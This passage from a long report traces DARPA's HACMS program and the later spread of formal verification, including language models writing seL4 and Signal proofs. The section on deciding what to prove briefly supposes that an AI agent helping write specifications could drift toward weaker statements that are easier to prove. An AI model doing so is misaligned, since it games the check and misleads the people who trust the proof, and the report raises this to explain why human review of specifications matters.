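Other governments paid for the two results that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS. Australian public money supported NICTA, where the seL4 team worked, and French public money supported INRIA, the national computer-science institute where Leroy wrote CompCert. seL4's proof cost about $6 million at Klein's higher rate of $700 a line. CompCert took far less work. Both projects used European proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL for seL4 and Coq for CompCert.

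DARPA then spent considerably more applying these results. The air team's budget alone, which Computerworld also put at US$18 million, was about three times the cost of the seL4 proof. NICTA was one of the five partners, so part of DARPA's money paid the Australian group to extend its own work. The money also paid for the Ivory and Tower languages, the AGREE and Resolute tools, and the rebuilding of the two aircraft, which DARPA hired a red team to attack. Fisher and colleagues note that all of the quadcopter's code is open source.

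June Andronick of the seL4 group credits HACMS with more impact than any other effort to move the kernel into industry. In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, Andronick (2019) also credits the open-source release of seL4's code and proofs. A company that adopts a new kernel has to redesign its system around it, and few would do that without trying the kernel first. She dates the growth in uptake to the five years before 2019. HACMS was running for much of that time, but the group had also released seL4 as open source in 2014, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

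Her account also describes how customers influenced the research. By working on real vehicles, the group learned what its kernel lacked, such as protection against timing leaks, proofs for several processor cores and cheaper ways to verify applications, and these gaps became its research agenda. The Little Bird's Intel processor, for example, gave the group a reason to start adapting the proof to that processor family. None of these problems is specific to weapons, and shaping this agenda is probably the clearest way HACMS contributed to general science.

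### A cycle that did not start

The "virtuous cycle" had to begin with military buyers who required proofs in their contracts. During Phase 3, HACMS researchers tried to interest such buyers by studying their systems: small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles drive themselves, control screens for ship machinery, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help, and some also applied the tools to part of the system. DARPA later wrote that it had successfully used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

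According to Fisher, the program's success led Congress to include Section 1657(c)(3) in the defense authorization act for 2019. The section directs the Department of Defense to study formal languages for software development, along with "methods and tools developed under various programs such as the HACMS program", but the study does not oblige contractors to formally verify their software.

DARPA meanwhile funded more research. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an Army article, list the main programs.

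| Program | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| SafeDocs | Check data entering and leaving a system |
| Assured Micropatching (AMP) | Repair programs whose source code nobody has |
| Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) | Help engineers design resistance to attack into a system |
| Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) | Evaluate the evidence that certifiers use to judge risk |
| V-SPELLS | Modernize large, old programs |
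| PROVERS | Make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers |

Two of these programs, AMP and V-SPELLS, deal with old code. Early in HACMS, Fisher's teams had given up trying to verify such code. In an AMP test, the Army secured an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. A red team that had broken into the vehicle's software still could not make it do anything the operator had not approved.

The Army article promotes formal methods, and its three authors all work with DARPA, but it describes the successes of the previous decade as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Defense News reported in February 2025 that some DARPA tools had reached military programs but that adoption "has been limited". In a June 2025 speech published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department and its suppliers had "not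 fully harnessed this potential".

### Why program managers held back

Fisher, who by then ran the DARPA office responsible for the tools, told Defense News that military programs tended to wait because researchers had not yet solved the whole problem. She also blamed "learned helplessness". The department had come to believe it could not prevent software flaws, so it spent billions of dollars repairing them after attacks.

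Managers also had more practical reasons, and DARPA's own briefing lists several. Some formal methods require considerable expertise, and software engineers face a steep learning curve. The tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take more time at the start. DARPA argues that later savings make up for this. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, said that "a slightly higher investment in time" at the start "practically" eliminates debugging.

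The word "slightly" does not fit seL4. By Fisher and colleagues' figures, proving the kernel correct took more than five times as much work as designing and writing it. McHenry's description may suit type systems or model checking better, but those methods guarantee less.

The estimates of the benefit are no firmer. Mills and colleagues report that DARPA expects broad use of formal methods to eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA's briefing says that roughly 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in a public catalog relate to parsing, the step in which a program reads and interprets incoming data. Neither document explains how DARPA arrived at its figure, and a verified parser would not prevent every parsing-related flaw. A manager with a fixed budget and deadline could reasonably ask for better evidence.

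Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to verify components that many systems can share, such as kernels, compilers and file systems. This makes sense for the department as a whole, but the first office to pay for verifying one bears costs that later users avoid. Each office therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, unless the department funds the work centrally or requires proofs.

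### PROVERS and the Accelerator

PROVERS addresses the skills shortage. In *Software security contract signed between BAE Systems and DARPA*, Daigle (2024) reports that BAE Systems, a large defense contractor, received $6 million under the program. Its engineers are to use formal methods to build a militarily relevant system, fit the tools into their usual development and certification process, and tell the toolmakers what problems they encounter.

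BAE's main complaint about existing tools is that people must rewrite proofs whenever the code or the specification changes. The seL4 team had the same problem when it added reply capabilities. DARPA wants the PROVERS tools to guide engineers toward designs that are easy to verify and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. If the tools do this, they would remove one of the main obstacles to wider use of formal verification, inside and outside defense. Unlike Boeing's engineers in HACMS, most engineers will not have the tools' inventors to help them.

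The Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, which DARPA announced in June 2025, offers funding to toolmakers that partner with defense contractors. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a program page, describes 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a military system, the partners apply their tools, and a red team assesses the system again. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a listing for applicants, gives December 2025 as the expected start, so the first projects would end in mid-2027.

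DARPA was also still working out how much assurance to ask for. In May 2026 it invited ideas for graded levels of resilience that would reflect a system's mission and budget. In slides from the same month, Shull (2026) proposes "ratcheting levels", in which a project starts with light methods and adds more formal ones depending on its needs and funds. Shull also asks how to make the technology intelligible to decision-makers without doctorates.

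A gradual approach makes it easier to begin, but manufacturers could stop at the lower rungs of a new set of levels. The Orange Book also had graded classes, and most manufacturers stopped well below the one that required proof because buyers did not ask for more.

### The Reaper pilot

The Reaper project is part of the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, a set of trials that DARPA and the military services jointly fund. Each trial runs for about 24 months, according to *Cybersecurity the focus of DARPA Resilient Software program* (Daigle, 2025). The partners will measure how much more resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise the work takes, then use what they learn to write a guide for other programs.

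HACMS did not make these measurements. The red team's results showed that rebuilding an aircraft's software could keep skilled attackers out, but a program manager could not learn from them what a similar rebuild would cost on a weapon in service.

Oren Edwards, an Air Force engineer responsible for the aircraft, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* that the new tools will analyze past versions of the Reaper's software, "all the way from the user interface to the flight control commands". Edwards expects this to show that the tools find flaws better than conventional testing does.

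Old software suits such a comparison because the Air Force has presumably since found and fixed many of its flaws. Suppose a past version had 50 flaws that were discovered only after testing had finished. If the tools find 40 of them without hints, that is good evidence that they catch flaws testers miss. But the comparison is fair only if similar effort goes into both methods. The same issue made it hard to judge how many of seL4's bugs more testing would have found. The comparison also measures how well the tools find faults, whereas the distinctive benefit of a proof is to show that no fault of a given kind remains.

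The published accounts do not make clear whether a Reaper will ever fly with verified software. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the aircraft's code "will be overhauled", but Edwards talks about analyzing old versions. The Department of Defense describes a retrofit between two red-team assessments, as in HACMS. Analyzing old versions would cost much less and interfere less with operations, but it would not make any aircraft in service more secure until someone changed its software.

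DARPA officials also differed in how much they promised. McHenry said at a meeting in June 2025 that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" (Daigle 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). Fisher told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled and well-resourced adversary could probably still break into a system built with formal methods, though with much more difficulty. The failed assumptions in seL4 support her more cautious view.

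DARPA's page reported no results in April 2026, and none seem to have appeared by that October. The 24 months run until about mid-2027, so the lack of results is weak evidence of how well the work is going. The Army, the Navy and a joint team from NASA and the Space Force are due to run the other three trials. In September 2025 the Army was considering a line of purchases instead of a single vehicle.

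The Reaper may not be in service much longer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of the aircraft in the war with Iran and now wants large numbers of a cheaper successor much sooner than it had planned.

A large fleet strengthens the case for proof, because engineers prove a design only once. A proof as expensive as seL4's would add $60,000 to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of 100, and $6,000 in a fleet of 1,000. A single flaw would also expose the whole fleet to the same remote attack, the danger that HACMS set out to address. But an office in a hurry is unlikely to accept a method that delays the first delivery. In the Army article, Major General Jake Kwon argues that formal methods should enter when the service first writes its requirements. The Reaper's successor will be a better test of whether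 the Air Force accepts that advice than a trial on old software.

### What contracts required by late 2026

Early in 2025 DARPA drafted a guide for companies that lack expertise in formal methods. According to its *Request for Information*, the guide would help them write a "Resilient Systems Implementation Plan" when they apply for DARPA funding. This comes close to the contract requirement that Fisher and colleagues had hoped for, but it applies to research proposals. The services, which buy the weapons, would have to adopt something similar for the cycle to start.

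A new department-wide software policy took effect in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* lists its main requirements, including automated testing throughout development, inventories of every third-party component, and faster contracting. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that developers must treat code from AI tools as unverified and put it through review and security testing. Neither account mentions a requirement for mathematical proof. Nine years after HACMS ended, the department's general software rules apparently still relied on testing and review.

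The Capstone might create a weaker incentive. Before a military system can be used, an official has to grant it an "authority to operate", and one aim of the trials is to speed up that decision. If officials accept proofs as evidence and approve verified systems sooner, contractors will have a reason to supply such systems even if no rule requires them to.

### Civilian use

The second half of the hoped-for cycle was that contractors would reuse their skills on civilian products such as medical devices. Andronick's 2019 list of seL4 users gives an idea of how far this had gone two years after the program:

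- Boeing and Rockwell Collins in aviation, and Rockwell Collins again for a soldier's helmet
- HRL, a research laboratory, and the US Army's vehicle research center, in automotive work
- a small satellite from UNSW, the university in Sydney
- RTI, which sells software for distributing data between machines
- HENSOLDT Cyber in industrial automation, and Penten in security products
- Genode, an open-source framework for building operating systems

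Several of these users are military suppliers or had taken part in HACMS, and the list contains no medical device. Some of the projects existed because DARPA gave small businesses grants to build products around seL4. The kernel had spread beyond weapons, but partly with defense money. The list does not include how many copies each user was running.

DARPA names NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives as civilian government users of tools from its later resilient-software programs, which include SafeDocs. Archives also benefit from safe parsers because they have to open files from many sources.

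McHenry made a much larger claim to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that Amazon Web Services had taken "early technology coming out of the HACMS program", tried it out and then applied it throughout its operations. Amazon does use formal methods widely, but Fisher and colleagues explain the origin of that work differently. They cite a 2014 account by Amazon engineers, who had turned to model checking because testing missed subtle design errors. HACMS was then two years old, and Fisher and colleagues do not connect it to Amazon's decision.

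Amazon verified part of its encryption library, s2n, with SAW, a tool from Galois, the company that created Ivory for HACMS. People and ideas may have moved from one project to the other through Galois, but this narrower link would not mean that Amazon adopted a DARPA technology and proved its worth for the military.

Civilian demand for verified software also existed long before HACMS. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*, list 32 verified systems that people can download or organizations use. Only three are plainly for military aircraft or ships. The software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, took the most effort, at 250 person-years, compared with 31 for seL4. A verified system used by Britain's air traffic controllers took more than 50.

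The survey is only a rough guide to demand. It counts any publicly available program, including research prototypes, and may miss secret military systems. It also records who uses a system, not who paid for the science behind it. Still, Sizewell B and the air traffic system suggest that a civilian industry will pay for verification when a failure could kill many people and regulators oversee its work.

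Most software companies face no such pressure. Andronick recalls that Tony Hoare, who published a method for proving programs correct in 1969, expected the fear of lawsuits to make companies use it. Forty years later he concluded that it had not, because a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed state-of-the-art practice. As long as hardly anyone proves software correct, omitting the proof is not negligent. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification might become a good investment if companies in some industries had to pay for the damage their bugs cause. A military contract can give companies a reason to verify their software, but a regulator, a court or an insurer could do so too.

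### Who keeps seL4 going

Work on the seL4 kernel continued after the public funding that created it ended. In 2020 its developers set up the seL4 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, to give companies a neutral, shared home for the project. In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian government research agency that had absorbed NICTA, ended its support for the research group. Heiser and some of his colleagues continued at UNSW Sydney, and Proofcraft took up some of the proof work.

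The proofs kept growing, with results for 64-bit Arm and RISC-V in 2026. But Australia had paid for a result that was useful to everyone and then declined to pay for its upkeep. A verified kernel needs upkeep because each new processor or feature requires more proof. Users of the free kernel benefit from that work whether or not they contribute, so they have the same incentive as military program offices to wait for others to pay for it.

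### Applying the method to a stock exchange

In September 2026 DARPA invited proposals for Intrinsic Market Resilience, a program about financial markets rather than vehicles. According to The Vanguard USA, the program will look for weaknesses in the rules of electronic markets that an enemy could exploit through ordinary trading. One of DARPA's examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, which it links to orders that traders never intended to execute.

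Researchers tried the method on the Nasdaq stock exchange in a preliminary study. They used the exchange's public regulatory filings to model about 10 percent of its order processing, then stated the property that the order book contains only orders that can be executed. An automated reasoning tool found counterexamples, much as AGREE had for the helicopter. A language model proposed extra assumptions so that the analysis would not stop at trivial flaws. The researchers changed the exchange model to forbid an unusual use of pegged orders, whose prices follow the market automatically, and proved the property for the changed version.

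The study shows that the technique transfers easily between subjects, since the steps would be the same for a flight computer. As is usual with such proofs, this one covers a partial model that people built from documents, and Nasdaq's real software may behave differently. DARPA wants teams to prove or find counterexamples to 95 percent of their conjectures by the last phase. That target measures the power of the tools, but not whether anyone has asked the right questions about a market.

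The program runs for 32 months. According to this account, no stock exchange asked for it. DARPA justifies it as protection against adversaries who want to cause chaos. DARPA also cites the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when the government used emergency defense powers to keep gas flowing to a utility that served military sites.

### Does military demand produce general methods?

DARPA funds research, while the Army, Navy and Air Force buy weapons. Only research funding played much part in this history. The services seldom asked for proofs after HACMS, just as agencies seldom bought the A1 systems that the Orange Book had described. Steady demand from military buyers never arrived in either case, so neither episode can show what it would produce.

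Defense research money has a better record. The grants of the 1970s helped create the Boyer–Moore prover, whose successor found civilian users. HACMS produced languages and analysis tools that do not depend on anything military, and a tested method for securing an old system by isolating its untrustworthy parts. DARPA says it has similar hopes for AI. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a search for high-assurance components for both defense and commercial use.

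The case against giving defense most of the credit is that civilian institutions in Australia and France took the hardest scientific steps first. They had already proved a whole kernel and a realistic compiler correct, and without those results DARPA would probably not have started HACMS. The solvers that HACMS relied on had become faster through an open annual competition, and Amazon adopted model checking independently.

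This evidence suggests that defense funding is more useful for turning a general result into a working system than for producing the result. This matters because research agencies rarely pay for helicopters, flight tests or months of professional attacks, and a company that did would have little reason to publish what it learned. Civilian industry can also finance very large verification efforts, as it did for Sizewell B, but software that shuts down one type of reactor has few other uses. HACMS produced tools and code that outsiders could use, largely because DARPA had paired each restricted vehicle with an open one.

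## AI systems that write proofs: seL4 and the Signal protocol

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years writing proofs by hand. In 2026 several research groups had language models write such proofs instead, and three of them tested their systems on seL4's own theorems. That November Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a widely used messaging app. The proofs in these projects are about ordinary code, and nobody has proved anything about the AI that writes them.

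### How a language model uses a proof assistant

A person using a proof assistant proves a theorem by typing commands called tactics. The assistant displays a *proof state*, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. Each tactic turns one state into another, for example by splitting a goal into two simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4. Many of the kernel's theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before program C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. In the example, C swaps two valid capabilities. The theorem is that if no kernel object contains a pointer to something that no longer exists before the swap, none does afterwards. The human proof has three steps. The first replaces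 the name of the swap operation with its definition. The second alternates between simplifying the goal and using a tactic called `wp`, which works backward from Q to find what must hold before each instruction. The third completes the proof.

A language model can propose tactics the same way it generates other text. The proof assistant runs each proposal and returns either a new proof state or an error message, and the model can then try again. Because a small trusted core checks every step, the model's mistakes waste computing time but cannot lead the proof assistant to accept a false theorem.

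This guarantee holds only if the core checks everything. An experimenter has to reject any Isabelle proof that contains "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean, the proof assistant that DeepMind used, has a similar weakness. The mathematics paper *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a Lean command that accepts a compiled program's result without having the core check it. A proof that uses the command also depends on the compiler, and a leftover file from an earlier build could cause Lean to accept a false result. Lean's main mathematics library excludes such proofs. Anyone who relies on a long machine-written proof should therefore find out which parts the core checked.

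He and colleagues gave the capability-swapping theorem to two large general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with web search off so they could not look up the answer. Both models recognized the setting, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist. They still failed after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. The test covered only one theorem, and both models date from late 2025, so the failure is weak evidence about newer ones.

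### Three experiments on seL4's theorems

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs. Each step was paired with a plain-language explanation, which the same Qwen model had written using the proof states before and after the step. Companies that are not allowed to send their code to an outside service can run a model of this size on their own computers.

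The trained model receives a theorem along with relevant definitions and lemmas, and writes the whole proof at once, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 percent). The 660 were all the theorems in a group of files that the seL4 project marks as important, and they covered all ten categories of seL4 proof. The best earlier result, 27.06 percent with GPT-4, came from a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

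He and colleagues had their model suggest one step at a time and used a program to search among the possibilities. The program keeps a tree of proof states and repeatedly expands the most promising one:

1. The model suggests several next steps, and Isabelle runs them.
2. Simple rules try to repair the rejected steps, for instance by replacing a lemma that does not exist with a similar one that does.
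3. Two tools look for counterexamples. If a goal is false in some case, no proof of it exists, so the program drops that state.
4. The program ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considered the steps leading to them.

If the model gives two successive steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their combined probability is 0.2, so the program explores the resulting state before one reached by a single step with probability 0.1. If the search gets stuck, an automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

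This system used fine-tuned models of at most about seven billion parameters and proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a public seL4 benchmark. The system that came with the benchmark had proved 88 of 1,077, or 8 percent. The new system also did better than Sledgehammer alone, so the model contributed something the older automation could not.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used existing models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, without further training. It searches the seL4 library for earlier proofs in which the proof state changed in a similar way, even if the wording differs, and gives the model fragments of them as a guide. In the best case, this raised the success rate by 26 percentage points over earlier methods, a relative gain of 186 percent, which implies a rise from about 14 to about 40 percent. In one setting, with the newer GPT-4.1, it did not beat the strongest rival.

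### Could the models have seen the answers?

The seL4 project published its proofs long before these experiments, so a model might reproduce a human proof from memory. Zhang and colleagues kept the proofs of their test theorems out of the training data they prepared, but Qwen2.5-Coder had already been trained on a vast amount of public code, which may have included seL4's proofs. Their model also proved 53.88 percent of 451 theorems from three other projects, but the existing proofs of those theorems were public too.

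Training data could also leak answers through theorems that closely resemble a test theorem. The seL4 developers adapted their proofs from one processor to the next, so a model may have trained on a nearly identical theorem for a different chip. Ahn and colleagues' system deliberately looks for such similarities. The failure of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 suggests that they had not memorized that proof, but they may have memorized others.

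How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer adding a feature to seL4 benefits from a model that imitates the existing proofs. A team verifying a new system has no existing proofs for a model to imitate, so these success rates probably overstate what it could expect.

The rates also leave out much of the original work. People had already stated every test theorem and knew it was true, whereas the seL4 team first had to discover the kernel's invariants. He and colleagues report that experts using their system spent 71.1 percent less effort on writing proofs, on average. That saving would reduce the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proof to about three if all that time had gone into writing the proof, but some of it went into working out what to prove.

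All three groups could run their experiments because the seL4 team had made its proofs public. Researchers in China, Switzerland, Britain and South Korea used the proofs as training material or as a test. Neither the Australian government nor DARPA had planned this benefit when they paid for the work.

### What DeepMind set out to prove about Signal

The Signal Protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. One of its aims is to limit the damage if someone steals a key. In simplified form, let k<sub>n</sub> be the key for message n. After each message the phone computes

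> k<sub>n+1</sub> = f(k<sub>n</sub>)

and deletes the old key. The function f is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A thief who copies k<sub>5</sub> cannot work back to k<sub>4</sub>, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute k<sub>6</sub> and every later key. To prevent this, the two phones regularly agree on a fresh secret and mix it into the next key. A thief who no longer has access to either phone does not learn the fresh secret and can't read what follows.

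Signal's actual mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, is more complex and includes cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. A separate procedure, PQXDH, sets up the first shared secret, even if the recipient is offline.

A proof of this design would still be valid if a programmer's mistake made the phone reuse an old key. Boyer and Moore had raised this objection to the Orange Book's design proofs. DeepMind's team therefore worked on a compiled version of libsignal, the protocol's reference software, for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. Proving properties of the machine instructions also removed the need to trust the compiler.

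The researchers acknowledged that earlier verification work by Signal had sped up their own, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying an Ars Technica report. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen began helping to analyze PQXDH in 2023 and later helped analyze a new part of the ratchet, including its implementation.

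### People, agents and 6.5 million lines

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people defined the scope and wrote instructions that prepared agents for different roles, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. The agents then described in Lean how Arm instructions, registers, memory and Linux processes behave.

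Next, researchers and several models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). AlphaProof Code is DeepMind's name for the whole system. Agents running on the Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. Other agents then audited the result and flagged 1 percent of it for human review.

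DeepMind's work took four calendar weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered. seL4 took 20 person-years, which a team shared over a much shorter period, but Tom's Hardware reports this as "twenty years" in its comparison. DeepMind did not disclose the cost, and nobody can work out how much cheaper the method was without knowing how many people took part and how much computing the agents used.

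The researchers also tested whether flawed code would violate their specifications. They put two long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which may only mean that the prover was not good enough. The test rules out specifications so weak that any code satisfies them. But the team knew about both bugs beforehand, so the test is limited evidence that the specifications would expose an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

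DeepMind researchers Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri call the result the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this. Cryspen had already analyzed part of the implementation, so the result is new because its proofs cover more of the code and extend to the machine instructions. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, also said that earlier verification "focused on smaller portions of the code".

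### What the Signal proof rests on

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These lines contain the specifications and the machine description. The table draws on this article and Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* to set out the scope.

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Setting up a connection and changing keys in one-to-one chats | Proved for the compiled code |
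| Low-level cryptographic functions, such as f in the example | Assumed secure, with their code unchecked |
| Behavior of the Arm processor and Linux | Described in Lean and trusted |
| Group chats | Outside the proof |
| The rest of the Signal app | Outside the proof |

Any of the trusted parts could be wrong. For example, a mistake in the description of one Arm instruction could undermine the proof, as happened with CompCert's description of its hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the proof would probably not catch extra code in the app that copied a user's messages, because such code could leave the encryption intact.

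Other groups are working on some of the gaps. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using Lean and AI agents to verify cryptographic algorithms, the kind of component that DeepMind assumed was secure. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) reports the launch of Signal Shot, a community effort to verify the Signal app as well as the protocol.

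Outside cryptographers should check the 26,000 trusted lines. A single reviewer would have had to read 1,300 lines each working day to finish within the project's four weeks. DeepMind said it would release the specifications and proofs, so others can repeat the review more slowly. That review is needed even though Kret welcomed the result, because Signal benefits from it. Chaudhuri warned of "a long distance to go" before the method could cover the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

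### Labor, repair and expertise

A smaller project gives a clearer measure of the saving. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help verify the part of the Move programming language that stops programs from misusing references to data. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that it took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That is a reduction of about three quarters, though it relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

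Claude handled routine cases, reused patterns from one part of the proof in another, and repaired proofs that had stopped working. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. Such repairs matter to BAE Systems, the contractor in DARPA's PROVERS program, which complained about having to rewrite proofs after every change. If a model can do most of those repairs, one of the largest running costs of verified software will fall.

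Changes that break invariants, as seL4's reply capabilities did, will probably still take a lot of work. Deciding on a new invariant is closer to the work Sergey did himself than to the work he left to Claude. The amount of work also depends on how engineers structure the code. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its developers compiled each code generator as a separate function, so a change to one mostly requires rechecking that function's proof.

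AI-written proofs also reduce the need for proof experts. An engineer who understands a flight computer but not `wp` could state a property and leave the proof to a model. But DeepMind still needed people who knew both cryptography and formal specification, and such people are scarce.

### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's paper, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of the team's effort went into specifications. The cryptography company Succinct had a similar experience when it used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its own papers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that the verification took people one to two times as long as writing the original paper, compared with the ten times that is common. Most of that labor went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed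 over dozens of rounds.

A checker cannot do this review because it has no access to what people meant. If a specification says that an attacker cannot read messages "after a key change" but defines a key change wrongly, a correct proof may not protect anyone. Agents that help write the specification add another risk. A slightly weaker statement is easier to prove, and an agent under pressure to finish could drift toward one without intending to deceive. Human review of every specification was therefore the most important safeguard in the Signal project.

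False assumptions and unverified code also remain. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents helped verify. Someone then used Claude to run it on random inputs and, after 105 million runs, found two bugs in code that the proof did not cover.

The proofs are also becoming too long for anyone to read. SafeJIT has 485,000 lines of proof for about 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of 75 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for the original seL4, partly because its proofs cover machine code on two types of processor. People don't need to read a proof to know that it is valid, provided the core has checked it. But the seL4 team found many of its kernel's design faults by writing the proofs, and people lose that way of finding faults when they don't write the proofs themselves. In the Signal project, some of that discovery seems to have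 come from writing the specifications instead. DeepMind's researchers found that writing them against real code was a "stress test for the literature", meaning the published descriptions of how the protocol works.

### Proofs by an AI and proofs about one

Lean checked the Signal proofs, so people could accept them without trusting Gemini 4 Carbon. A false proof would fail the check even if the model were unreliable or tried to deceive its users. Proof writing is therefore an unusually safe task to give to an AI system, as long as people control the specification and the checker.

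That safety comes from the task and does not carry over to the model's other work. If the same model advises a commander or operates a computer, no core checks its output against a specification, and the theorems about libsignal do not limit what it does. A proof about the model would need a specification of the model's own behavior, and its subject would be billions of parameters instead of Signal's machine instructions. People can sometimes write such a specification for a small neural network with a few numerical inputs.

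## ACAS Xu: verifying a neural network for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory later trained small neural networks to imitate that table. In 2017 a Stanford team proved several properties of these networks, which is still the best-known success in verifying a learned system.

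### Replacing a table with networks

Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The part of ACAS Xu that advises turns uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
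- the intruder's heading, measured the same way
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

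The designers used dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, to score each advisory in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still needed more than 2 gigabytes. That was too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

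The researchers first tried decision trees, which sort situations by a series of threshold questions. Even trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in the network's scores can change its advice. Julian and his colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily during training if they pushed the best advisory's score toward the others. The network's advice then matched the table's for 90 to 94 percent of turning advisories, up from 72 to 74 percent.

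In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The researchers attribute this to the network's smooth output, which removes the jumps between neighboring table entries. But simulation mainly measures average performance, and a network that sometimes departs from its table could give dangerous advice in a rare situation.

To speed up the system, the researchers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each for one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five inputs, produces five scores and has about 13,000 parameters. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

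The networks were an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables, and proposes compressing them with decision diagrams instead of neural networks.

### Why a specification was available

Each ACAS Xu input is a number with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a situation by giving a range for each one. "The intruder is near and approaching from the left" becomes a range of distances, a range of directions and so on. The required advice is a comparison between scores. In the 45 networks the lowest score wins, so a typical specification has this form:

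> For every input x with l<sub>i</sub> ≤ x<sub>i</sub> ≤ u<sub>i</sub> for i = 1, …, 5, the score of "strong right" is lower than the other four scores.

Here l<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>i</sub> are the lowest and highest permitted values of input i. Anyone who understands the geometry of an encounter can judge whether the requirement makes sense, even if they know nothing about the network, but nobody can write such input ranges for a camera image.

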